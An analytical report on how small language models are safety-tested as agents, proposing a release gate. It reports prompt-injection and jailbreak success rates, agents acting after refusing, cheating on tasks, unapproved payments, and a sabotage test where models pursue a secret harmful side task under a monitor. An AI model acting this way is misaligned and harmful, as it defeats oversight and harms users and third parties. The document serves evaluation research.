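The lack of a live user probably widens the gap too. Some models respond first with a question, such as whether the user owns the server they want to break into. A real user could lie and get help on the next turn, but in Arena's test nobody replied, so the run would probably have counted as safe. The 2.1% may therefore be lower than the rate in actual use.

Researchers could test for a causal effect by running each request twice, once with the model free to call a tool immediately and once with the model required to describe the task in a sentence first. Hahm and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they forced responses to begin with "I can't", but those words are themselves a refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neutral sentence would also help.

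#### Acting before refusing

凤凰网 reports that models refused only after acting in 29.5% of cases, but doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of. That would be about 16,000 cases if it is a share of all runs, or at most about 14,000 if it is a share of refusals, since no more than 85% of runs could have been refusals. Both readings fit the other published figures.

Either way, the behavior is common, but it is not necessarily harmful. The 29.5% measures how often a final refusal followed some action in Arena's sandbox, which could be as minor as listing the files in a folder. Cartagena and Teixeira's GAP rate, by contrast, counts only runs with a forbidden call.

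### Asking five times

When Arena counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of five runs, the average failure rate rose from about 15% to 28.8%, and the rate for MiniMax M3.1 Flash rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. The runs were separate, so they resemble a user starting again rather than arguing with the model.

The rise is smaller than it would be if every run carried the same independent risk. At 15% per run, the chance of at least one failure in five would be

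$$1 - 0.85^5 = 0.556,$$

or about 56%. Part of the gap between 56% and 28.8% arises because the models differ. A model with a 44% compliance rate fails on most requests within two or three runs, so its later failures add little to the count. But even the widest spread of compliance rates that fits the published figures would bring the expected rate down only to about 46%.

The rest of the gap must come from failures clustering on certain requests. The calculation for MiniMax shows this within a single model. With an independent 44.2% risk on each run, it would have failed at least once on

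$$1 - 0.558^5 = 0.946,$$

or about 95% of requests. That would leave about 40 requests on which it never complied, but there were about 233.

Clustering also means a model often fails repeatedly on the same request. Among model-request pairs with at least one failure, the model complied in an average of 2.6 of the five runs ($5 \times 0.15 / 0.288$). A single run would have exposed about half of these pairs.

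The failures could be spread in different ways and still produce the same two averages. The table shows the two extremes that fit these averages, assuming each combination of model and request has a fixed risk of failure per run.

| | Failures concentrated | Failures spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable combinations | 30% | 11.2% |
| Compliance per run on those | 50% | 100% |
| Compliance per run on the rest | 0% | 4.3% |
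| At least one failure in 5 runs | 29% | 29% |
| At least one failure in 20 runs | 30% | 63% |

In the first case, a persistent user would gain almost nothing after the fifth attempt, whereas in the second, the user would eventually get help with almost anything. Arena could narrow this down by publishing how many combinations failed once, twice and so on up to five times.

Judge errors could be mistaken for the second case. If the judges wrongly marked a random 2% of safe runs as compliant, a model that never complied would still appear to fail at least once on about 10% of requests. The same error rate would account for more than half of Inkling's 3.6%, but very little of MiniMax's 44.2%. 凤凰网 reports no human check of the judges. ShellBench's judge, which graded a different kind of failure, seems to have marked too many runs as unsafe.

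We can also use the repeated runs to roughly estimate the chance variation that may have inflated Gupta and colleagues' conditioned divergence. In Arena's data, a run in which the agent didn't comply would be followed by one in which it did about 9% of the time in the first case above and 4% in the second. Variation of that size would make up a large part of Command R 7B's divergence but a small part of Qwen3 14B's. The comparison is loose because the models and requests differ and Arena repeated agent runs, not chat replies.

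Arena's results cannot show whether chat refusals predict how the models behave as agents, because no chat scores have been published for the same 735 requests. Running those requests on the same 15 models without tools would provide the scores. It would also show whether the requests an agent repeatedly fails on are ones the model refuses in chat.

### Attacks from the public

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security, collects real requests through public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave, and uses the attacks in its own tests. Participants compete for prizes and change their wording when an attack fails, so they are closer to determined attackers than to ordinary users. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks.

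In the November 2026 competition, the share of participants' messages that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are lower than many of Arena's, but they don't show that the attackers were less effective than ordinary users, because Arena's rates are per run and cover different models and forbidden behavior. Success also depended on the attacker, as only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever broke a model.

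*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models did worst on a new tracker of agent behavior, apparently Gray Swan's. Small models are often open-weight, but this result is not evidence about size. Hosted models may also have filters that downloaded models lack.

An older result from Gray Swan includes a hosted model known to be lightweight, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to bring about 44 harmful agent behaviors in 22 models. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* from that period lists Claude 3.5 Haiku with successful attacks in 2.45% of chats. That was worse than the larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.61%), the same as o3 and slightly better than GPT-4.5 (2.58%). A model's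 developer seems to have mattered at least as much as its size, as in the jailbreak tests, though all of these models are old.

The current tracker could help test whether chat safety predicts agent behavior. One of its benchmarks measures how often jailbreaks get a model to help with chemical weapons, and another measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker's front page shows results on both for three of the newest models.

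| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded (chemical) | Agent runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, but two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six. Two of the models also come from the same developer. The chemical benchmark covers 54 models and the cheating benchmark covers 20, so comparing every model that appears in both would be more informative, especially if the lightweight models were analyzed separately.

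### Ordinary agent sessions

Most people who use agents are not trying to do harm. Arena also ranks agents using live sessions, in which users ask models to write and debug code, research topics on the web, create documents and analyze files. Unlike the safety test, these sessions include follow-up from real users. They are also a better guide to which harmless tasks a tester should include, since agents have most of their chances to make careless mistakes on these tasks.

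Arena also found in the session data that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice, because they took more steps or users needed more turns to get a satisfactory result. Extra steps can also make a task less safe. If each tool call carried an independent 0.5% risk of a harmful action, a task with 10 calls would go wrong about 5% of the time, and one with 30 calls about 14%. So a small agent that is as safe as a larger one on each call could still be more likely to cause harm during a task if it makes more calls.

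## What developers test before releasing small models

Outside researchers have run most of the tests so far, usually after a model's release. Developers publish their own results in a system card or model card, a report released with the model. Recent cards for lightweight hosted models include agent tests, but the amount of testing varies by developer.

### Claude Haiku 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, its current small model, on October 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends it for customer support, browser use and coding work delegated by larger models. Much of this work involves calling tools.

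The chat figures below come from *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the agent figures come from Anthropic's summary of the system card (Anthropic, 2026). A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered safely | – | 99.71% | – |
| Harmless chat requests refused | 3.05% | 0.82% | – |
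| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Permitted security requests assisted | 88.7% | 98.9% | – |
| Harmful computer-use tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |

Anthropic ran the coding requests in Claude Code, its own coding agent. It tested 61 harmful requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, ten times each. For the computer-use test, the model controlled a computer in a closed environment and received 112 harmful tasks, including collecting people's data without permission.

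Haiku 5.5 gave a harmful answer to 0.29% of harmful chat requests, but it failed to refuse 15.7% of the harmful coding requests and 17.4% of the computer-use tasks. Both agent rates are more than 50 times the chat rate, but they aren't directly comparable with it because the tests use different requests and scoring. A chat answer can be safe without being a refusal, and an agent that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task. Anthropic could measure the effect of the tools more directly by sending Haiku the same 61 coding requests as plain chat.

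The chat test also used a near-final version of claude.ai's system prompt, but a company that builds an agent on Anthropic's developer interface (API) writes its own. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than before in long conversations about weapons through the API with no system prompt. The prompt made almost no difference in the election tests. The model answered all 300 harmful requests safely with and without it, and behaved appropriately throughout 98% of longer conversations with the prompt and 99% without it.

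The new model was better than Haiku 4.5 at telling harmful coding requests from permitted ones. Its refusal rate on harmful requests was 18 percentage points higher, and it helped with permitted requests 10 percentage points more often.

Haiku 5.5 also refused slightly more harmful agent tasks than the much larger Opus 5.5, but the difference was about three points on each test, too small to mean much with 61 requests and 112 tasks. Haiku was clearly weaker against prompt injection. In the benchmark by Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, attackers succeeded against Haiku within 15 attempts in 0.2% of coding cases, 4.0% of tool-use cases and 24.4% of graphical-interface cases. The last figure is a particular concern because Haiku is sold for browser use.

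Anthropic also reports a second injection test, with far better results. An automated attacker, trained against earlier Claude models, tried 54 coding and computer-use scenarios 200 times each. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5. To compare this with the 24.4%, suppose every graphical case in the first benchmark carried the same risk on each attempt. The risk per attempt would then be

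$$1-(1-0.244)^{1/15} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8%. If some cases were easier to attack than others, the average would be higher. The first benchmark thus gives a success rate at least 18 times that of the second. One possible reason is that an attacker trained on older models learned weaknesses that Anthropic has since fixed. A buyer who saw only the second test would think the problem was nearly solved.

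The summary has no figure for accidental damage on harmless requests, such as deleting the wrong file, but it does cover deliberate sabotage. Anthropic gave each model an ordinary job and a secret harmful side task, such as planting a hidden way into a computer system, and had an automated monitor watch it. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's low rate partly to declining to try and partly to being caught, so the rate is only partly evidence of restraint.

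### GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Haiku is GPT-6 Luna, launched in September 2026. It appears to be the current version of Luna, because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers newer versions of the Astra and Sol models but not of Luna.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers both models in one card. The table compares it with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the flagship model, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra. It shows which topics have their own section under safe completions, robustness or obeying restrictions.

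| Topic | Astra | Terra | Sol and Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging chat prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agentic safe completions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Respecting warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Declining a planted chance to cheat on hacking problems | Yes | Yes | No |

"Safe completion" is OpenAI's term for an answer that helps as far as it safely can, which may include a refusal. The Sol and Luna card has sections on safe completions in chat and for users under 18, but none on safe completions by agents. It does include tests related to careless or unauthorized action, such as whether the models respect warnings and obey restrictions.

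OpenAI may have run the test despite the missing section and published the result with the September launch, or it may have expected Astra's result to carry over. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained the two models with methods similar to Astra's. But despite the similar training, Luna failed a safety criterion twice as often as Astra in Koc and colleagues' test of everyday errands.

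Test results for smaller versions were already less prominent in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card focused on the two main models and put results for the others in an appendix. The others included a "nano" version made for developers, many of whom would have built tools around it.

Agent tests can also find problems that have no equivalent in chat, such as changing a file that the user wanted left alone, which a model cannot do without tools. OpenAI found that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

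OpenAI's choice of test settings can widen the gap between a published safety score and an agent's behavior. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because that represents most usage, and the capability tests at the highest. The low setting makes sense for testing chat, but an agent on a long task may run at a higher one. Zhou and colleagues found that the setting changed both how much harm GPT-6.1 Sol did and how much useful work it finished. A buyer would need safety results at the setting the agent will use.

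### Small open-weight models

Developers of small open-weight models have often published much less. In its 2025 model card for Gemma 3, Google described tests of child safety, content safety and representational harms. It reported minimal violations at every model size but gave no rates, and it used only English prompts.

That leaves a buyer unable to tell the model sizes apart. Yu and colleagues later found that the 1B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 refused at almost the same rate in chat but at very different rates with a search tool. Xu and colleagues' prompt-injection tests provide a direct comparison for the newer Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 models. But outsiders can test an open-weight model only after its developer has released the weights. If the developer learns of a problem then, it can publish a new version but cannot recall downloaded copies.

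### When developers' own rules require more

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework link safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Each company tests whether its model could, for example, significantly help someone make a biological weapon. If the model reaches the framework's threshold, the company must add safeguards before release.

Small models used to fall below these thresholds because they lacked the skills. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that o4-mini did not reach the "High" level in any of its three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. That October, Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under a less strict safety standard than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

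Developers now apply some of the same risk classifications and safeguards to the newest hosted small models as to larger ones. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, the same as the larger models in its family. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as able to significantly help a person with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and gave it the same filters against this as the larger Opus 5.

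Reaching a threshold does not necessarily lead to more agent testing, because the safeguards target the capability that triggered them. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen won't stop an agent from paying a bill twice, and neither of the weapons thresholds concerns carelessness with a customer's records. Anthropic did run a wide range of agent tests on Haiku 5.5, as it had on its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 covers the model's safety as an agent as well as weapons risks.

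#### What a larger model's tests can show

Anthropic relied partly on tests of larger models for the higher thresholds. Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher threshold for automating AI research, and Haiku 5.5 is much less capable, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku had not reached it either. It used a similar argument for new biological weapons. For known weapons, it ran only automated tests on Haiku, without the human experts and participants it uses for frontier models.

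This is a reasonable way to establish a limit on capability, because if a stronger model cannot do something, a weaker one from the same developer probably can't either. There can be exceptions. Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did, although Anthropic found that it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

The same argument does not work for behavior, because a smaller model can be more or less likely to refuse than a larger model in the same family, and easier or harder to hijack. Opus 5.5's results would have predicted fairly well how often Haiku 5.5 refused harmful agent tasks, but they would have understated its overall risk from prompt injection by a factor of seven.

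### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find. These requirements took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is

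$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so its compute was roughly

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23},$$

or 7% of the threshold. Qwen3 14B, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 30%. A model with 14 billion parameters would need about 119 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so nearly every small open-weight model falls below it.

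Some models with many total parameters may also fall below the threshold, because the estimate counts only the parameters in use at a time. Inkling 2 Small uses 17 billion at a time and would need about 98 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Haiku 5.5 and Luna can't be estimated this way because their developers have not disclosed the models' sizes.

Below the threshold, developers' duties are mostly paperwork. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set $10^{23}$ operations as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B are both above that line. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Openly licensed models are exempt from most of the documentation. None of these duties requires testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, in chat or as an agent. For models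 released before August 2, 2025, including these two, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing a systemic risk. It may consider, among other criteria, the model's autonomy, the tools it can access and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. These criteria suit a popular small agent much better than compute does, but they apply only if the Commission decides to act.

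Fine-tuning rarely creates new duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's obligations for the change only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would be about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Yet in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on harmless web tasks made the same model complete harmful tasks far more often. A company could make a similar change, and no one would be obliged to test the result.

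### Reasons for testing small models less

The usual reason for lighter testing is that a less capable model can do less damage. That argument is persuasive for hacking. Pogorelec reports that, with its safeguards off, a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 stricter cybersecurity safeguards than Haiku 4.5 but lighter ones than its other recent models, so that it can help with more defensive work.

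The argument is weak for everyday harm. Sending a private file to the wrong person takes no special skill, and small models sometimes do such damage because they are less capable. Kovalenko and Redchych's fine-tuned small models learned to make purchases before they learned to ask for permission. Low capability is also a poor reason to test less if the developer expects customers to connect the model to better tools.

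Cost is a fairly weak reason to skip testing small models as agents. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices starting at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agent run that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs about 1.25 cents, so 1,000 runs would cost $12.50. Building realistic test environments and checking the judges costs far more, but a developer that has already done this for a large model can reuse the work. A small company releasing its first open-weight model has no earlier work to reuse, though it could begin with public benchmarks.

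Developers can also argue that safety depends on the finished product. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic advises companies using its API to add their own safeguards. Some of the responsibility belongs to those companies, since only the company that builds a hospital assistant knows which records each employee may open. The AI Act similarly places many of the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, on whoever supplies the finished system, whatever the size of the model inside it.

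But a deployer may not be able to fix a model by adding safety reminders to the system prompt, which is the safeguard it is most likely to try first. In Gupta and colleagues' test, these reminders worked well for Gemma 3 27B but made almost no difference to Mistral 7B. A company choosing between the two would need to know this before building anything, and the developer is best placed to tell the company.

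## Which agent tests should decide a release

A release gate is a test that a model must pass before its developer releases it, with the pass mark set in advance. Official guidance on testing agents is at an early stage and deals more with how to run tests than with which results should stop a release.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide for evaluators from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, does not cover agent tests. It refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on its researchers' work on how reliably agents behave. NIST plans voluntary guidelines specifically for agents under its *AI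 Agent Standards Initiative*, but said at the launch that these were still to come.

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes a three-tier release gate. The developer first checks offline that nothing has got worse, then stress-tests the agent in a sandbox, and finally gives it to a few users under monitoring, ready to withdraw it quickly. After every later change to the model, its memory rules or its tools, the developer reruns past incidents and known attacks. The last tier works for a hosted model, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

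The Institute of Foundation Models reached different conclusions about chat and agent use after testing its K2-Horizon family, six open-weight models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, in both settings. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the score for refusing plainly harmful requests in chat fell only from 97.6% for the largest model to 87.3% for the smallest. As an agent, the largest model fully refused just 58% of 194 harmful tasks that came directly from the user. In 25 of 40 prompt-injection tasks, it gave the attacker at least partly usable help or completed an unsafe action. The developers concluded that chat use looked viable for the three largest models, but that their results did not support unattended agents or agents with broad permissions at any size. They still released all six models, using the conclusion to advise users rather than to decide the release.

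### A proposed gate

The following gate is a proposal, and its limits are matters of judgment. It keeps the survey's order, running tests that need fewer resources first, and uses the sandbox tier to test for failures seen in small agents.

A chat-refusal test should come first because it takes few resources to run. It should use several kinds of jailbreak, since current models score almost the same on plain harmful requests, and include harmless requests to catch over-refusal. A model that does badly should get more training before it goes on to agent tests. A good score only qualifies the model for those tests and can't make up for failing them.

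| Agent test | What it catches | Existing benchmarks | What the score misses | Fit for small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks with harmless twins | An agent that does harm because its user asks | AgentHarm, SafeArena, SEAM | Many cases where harm depends on the user's permissions | Good, if testers count attempts as well as completed harm |
| The same requests in chat and with tools | Refusals that disappear once the model has tools | Gupta and colleagues' matched triples | Harm on requests the model already accepts in chat | Good, because a single call is enough |
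| Prompt injection | An agent that an outsider can redirect | AgentDojo, InjecAgent | Attackers who adapt to the model | Fair, if testers report malformed calls separately |
| Ordinary tasks with irreversible actions | Payments, deletions and messages the user did not approve | EffectWorld, ShellBench | In EffectWorld, wrong actions that the user approves | EffectWorld is good, but ShellBench may be too hard |

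Failing the harmful-task test should block release, because the victims are usually people other than the user, and they have no say in the agent's setup. A reasonable limit for now is to allow unsafe calls on fewer than 20% of tasks. That is lax, but Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to refuse about one in six harmful tasks in Anthropic's tests, so a much lower limit might exclude every current small model. Developers should lower the limit as models improve.

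The test of ordinary tasks should also block release, with a much stricter limit of 1%. Most users are honest, so an agent has far more chances to make a careless payment than to help with a fraud. Chat-refusal scores don't indicate how likely an agent is to make careless payments. The limit applies to the model together with the harness its developer recommends, so a developer can meet it by having software block actions the user hasn't approved.

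Failing a prompt-injection test should block only some uses of a model. Of the 13 small models that Xu and colleagues tested without a defense, 12 would exceed a 1% limit. Blocking all 12 from every use would rule out jobs in which the agent never reads a stranger's text, such as sorting a user's own photos. A model that fails should not be used as an agent that both reads outside material and can change something, unless it passes a retest with a defense in place.

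Buyers can use conditioned divergence on the matched requests to judge how far to trust the chat score, but the divergence should not decide the release, because a developer could lower it by making the model worse. Suppose a model refuses 100 requests in chat but makes an unsafe call on 20 of them with tools, which is a divergence of 20%. If the developer retrains the model to comply with those 20 in chat as well, the divergence falls to zero but the agent does as much harm as before. This retraining would not lower the unsafe-call rate on the tool versions, so that rate can count toward the limit for harmful tasks.

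Developers should also publish results from pressure tests, such as the blackmail scenario, but without a pass mark, because the rates change too much with small details of the story.

### Separating words, actions and inability

Testers should score what an agent does separately from what it writes. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a multilingual test of unethical requests, uses a judge to assign one of four labels: the agent complied, refused in words while its tool call did the harm, redirected, or left an ambiguous record. Redirecting means using the tool defensively, for example by emailing the request to a compliance office. A crude rule that flags every email containing the sensitive material would count that email as harm. The ambiguous label covers calls with empty arguments and calls that only gather information.

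Small models also produce many outputs that are neither refusals nor working calls. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* counts a reply that only claims inability as a non-refusal, so incompetence doesn't raise the refusal rate. But incompetence can still lower the unsafe-call rate. Testers should therefore report malformed calls separately and calculate the unsafe-call rate twice, once counting them all as safe and once counting them all as harmful. *Safety, or Just Capability?* did this for InjecAgent, where the share of valid outputs ranged from 39% to 100%.

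Reports should also give the call rate and the success rate on harmless tasks beside every safety figure. In the K2-Horizon tests, the 32B model avoided giving usable harmful help in 59.1% of harmful runs, almost the same as the 375B model's 58.3%. But it completed only 66.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.0% for the larger model, and the developers attribute part of its apparent safety to a lack of ability. The 0.9B model avoided usable harm in 90% of harmful website tasks, compared with 65% for the largest model, but the developers suspect it may have been unable to operate the sites.

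The gate can guard against this by requiring a minimum success rate on the harmless twins, perhaps 60%. Below that rate, a low harm rate would count as inconclusive, and the developer would need easier tasks or a harness that tolerates more errors before claiming a pass.

### Testing what people will run

A developer should name the exact harness version and system prompt behind each result, and test more than one of each. Koc and colleagues ran the same everyday tasks in five harnesses. GLM-5.3 Flash, one of their cheaper models, passed 24% of attempts in Claude Code and 10% in Codex. Passing required work that was both correct and safe, so the gap may not reflect safety alone, but it is large enough to matter. The system prompt can matter more than the harness. Across the three prompts that Cartagena and Teixeira compared, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage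 points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected.

A reasonable minimum would be two harnesses and three system prompts: one neutral, one with safety reminders and one that encourages tool use. The release decision should depend on the model's result in its worst combination of harness and prompt, because the developer can't know what its customers will write. An average would let a good result with safety reminders hide a bad one without them.

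People often run small models in compressed (quantized) form, and the compressed copies need their own tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared compressed copies of six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine copies, text quality held steady or improved while the chat-refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose main quality score had gone up, so a developer who checked only answer quality would have approved it. The compression format made a big difference. In a common 5-bit format, no model's refusal rate moved by more than three points when a model judged the refusals.

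Compression can also change how an agent uses tools without changing how often it succeeds. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated customer service. Compressing Gemma 4 31B to four bits barely changed its success rate (66.7% before, 65.4% after), but the share of its calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The success rate barely changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. With only two allowed, the compressed copy would have fallen 17 points behind the original.

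These errors were not harmful in themselves, and the one small model in the study, Qwen3.5 9B, showed no significant change. Jang and colleagues found significant damage in two of the ten combinations of model and setting they tested. They found that neither size nor architecture predicted the damage, so a developer has to test each copy it publishes.

Developers can't test every fine-tuned version that their customers might make, but they can fine-tune one version themselves on harmless web tasks like those that Hahm and colleagues used, then run the harmful tasks again. They could then warn customers how easily ordinary fine-tuning makes the model less likely to refuse harmful tasks.

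### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent gets through $n$ independent tasks without an unsafe call. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 clean tasks the bound is 0.99%, just enough to support a claim of "below 1%". One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and the tester would need about 475 tasks in total, with no second failure, to bring it back below 1%.

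This bound is one-sided, meaning it limits only how high the rate could be. The exact 95% intervals that Cartagena and Teixeira use are normally two-sided, and for 300 clean runs such an interval would extend to 1.2%. A gate therefore has to specify the type of interval in advance, or a developer could choose the more favorable one afterwards.

The tasks must also be independent. Repeats of the same task are not, because failures tend to cluster on certain requests, as Arena's repeated runs showed. If a test runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no failures, in the worst case its 300 runs show only what 30 single runs would, that the failure rate is below about 10%. AgentDojo has a similar problem because its 949 pairs reuse 97 user tasks. If an attack's success depended mostly on the user's task, a result of no successful attacks would show only that the rate is below 3%, so a 1% limit would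 need a larger set of tasks.

Jang and colleagues allow for clustering by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the repeats of a task together. If there are no failures, every resample also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero, so the tester should use the 3/n rule instead, with $n$ as the number of different tasks. For larger sets of results, NIST proposes generalized linear mixed models in AI 800-3. It found that these models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods, though its examples were question-answering tests.

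Repeats are still worthwhile because agents are inconsistent. In ShellBench, agents passed 43% of single attempts but passed all three attempts at the same task only 26.5% of the time. The release gate should run each task three times and count it as failed if any run is unsafe.

A 300-task test can reject a good agent. An agent that fails one task in 1,000 has a failure rate of one-tenth the 1% limit, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 300 tasks, which is enough to fail the test. With 1,000 tasks, an agent can fail four and still have an upper bound below 1% on its failure rate, so the same agent would pass more than 99% of the time. A developer that trusts its model has a reason to pay for the longer test.

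An agent that passes can still do a good deal of harm. If it carries out 10,000 tasks a day and fails at just under 1% of them, it will make almost 100 unapproved payments, deletions or similar mistakes a day.

### An 8B model at the gate

A hypothetical open-weight model with 8 billion parameters refuses 285 of 300 harmful requests (95%) in chat and very few harmless ones, so it passes the first screen. A buyer might expect it to act harmfully on about 5% of harmful requests.

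The developer now gives the model tools and runs the same 300 harmful requests as agent tasks, along with a harmless version of each. The developer also runs 300 tasks for each of the other two tests. The table shows results for the worst combination of harness and system prompt. The developer repeats the harmful tasks on a four-bit copy of the model, the version most people would run on a laptop.

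| Test | Result | 95% upper bound | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | Unsafe call on 42 of 300 | 17.7% | 20% | Pass |
| Harmless twins | 234 of 300 completed (78%) | – | At least 60% | Harm result is valid |
| Ordinary tasks | Unapproved or repeated action on 9 of 300 | 5.2% | 1% | Fail |
| Prompt injection | 45 of 300 attacks succeeded | 18.8% | 1% | Fail |
| Harmful tasks, four-bit copy | Unsafe call on 66 of 300 | 26.3% | 20% | Fail |

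The full model makes unsafe calls on 42 harmful tasks (14%), almost three times the rate expected from its chat score. In 34 of those tasks, the model had refused the same request in chat. It refused 285 requests in chat, so its conditioned divergence is 12% (34 of 285). That figure goes in the published results but does not affect the release decision.

The failures on ordinary tasks are six payments without approval and three orders placed twice. Software can prevent the unapproved payments by holding every payment until the user approves it. Repeating the test would then prove little, because an unapproved payment would be impossible. The developer should instead count how often the agent asks the user to approve the wrong payment, since a busy user might approve it without checking.

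To reduce the duplicate orders, the harness can attach a unique key to each order so that the shop recognizes a repeat. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study of frontier agents in which such keys cut repeated writes from 28% to 4%. The keys would help but might not be enough to meet a 1% limit.

The developer can deal with prompt injection by adding a defense such as CapLite and repeating the test, or by recommending the model only for agents that read no outside material.

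The four-bit copy is harder to deal with. If the model were hosted, the company could decline to offer that version. With open weights, anyone can make the copy quickly, so its failure counts against the original. The developer should hold back the weights until a four-bit copy also passes the harmful-task test. A buyer who looked only at the 95% would have seen no reason for the delay.

### Objections to a gate

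#### The deployer's system matters more

A deployer's controls can do more for safety than the choice of model. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns a company's written policy into fixed checks on tool calls. In a simulated bank, these checks cut successful injection attacks to zero for two unrelated models, Llama 3.3 70B and a Gemma model. The checks also lowered success on harmless tasks by 2 percentage points for Llama and 8 for Gemma.

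This is a good reason to test a model together with the controls its developer recommends, but not to skip testing the model on its own. Controls stop only what their policies cover, and many people who download a small model will run it without any.

#### A weak agent can do little harm

This holds for advanced hacking but not for harm in general. In the K2-Horizon tests, the 0.9B model gave at least partly usable harmful help on every task in which the user directly asked it to run malicious code, compared with 77% for the 375B model. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only 13 such tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the small model was clearly capable of the harm.

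#### Developers will train to the test

Any public test that decides a release gives developers a reason to train on its tasks. Training against a type of failure is welcome, but a model may learn to behave well only with the tools in the test, as Kovalenko and Redchych's small models did.

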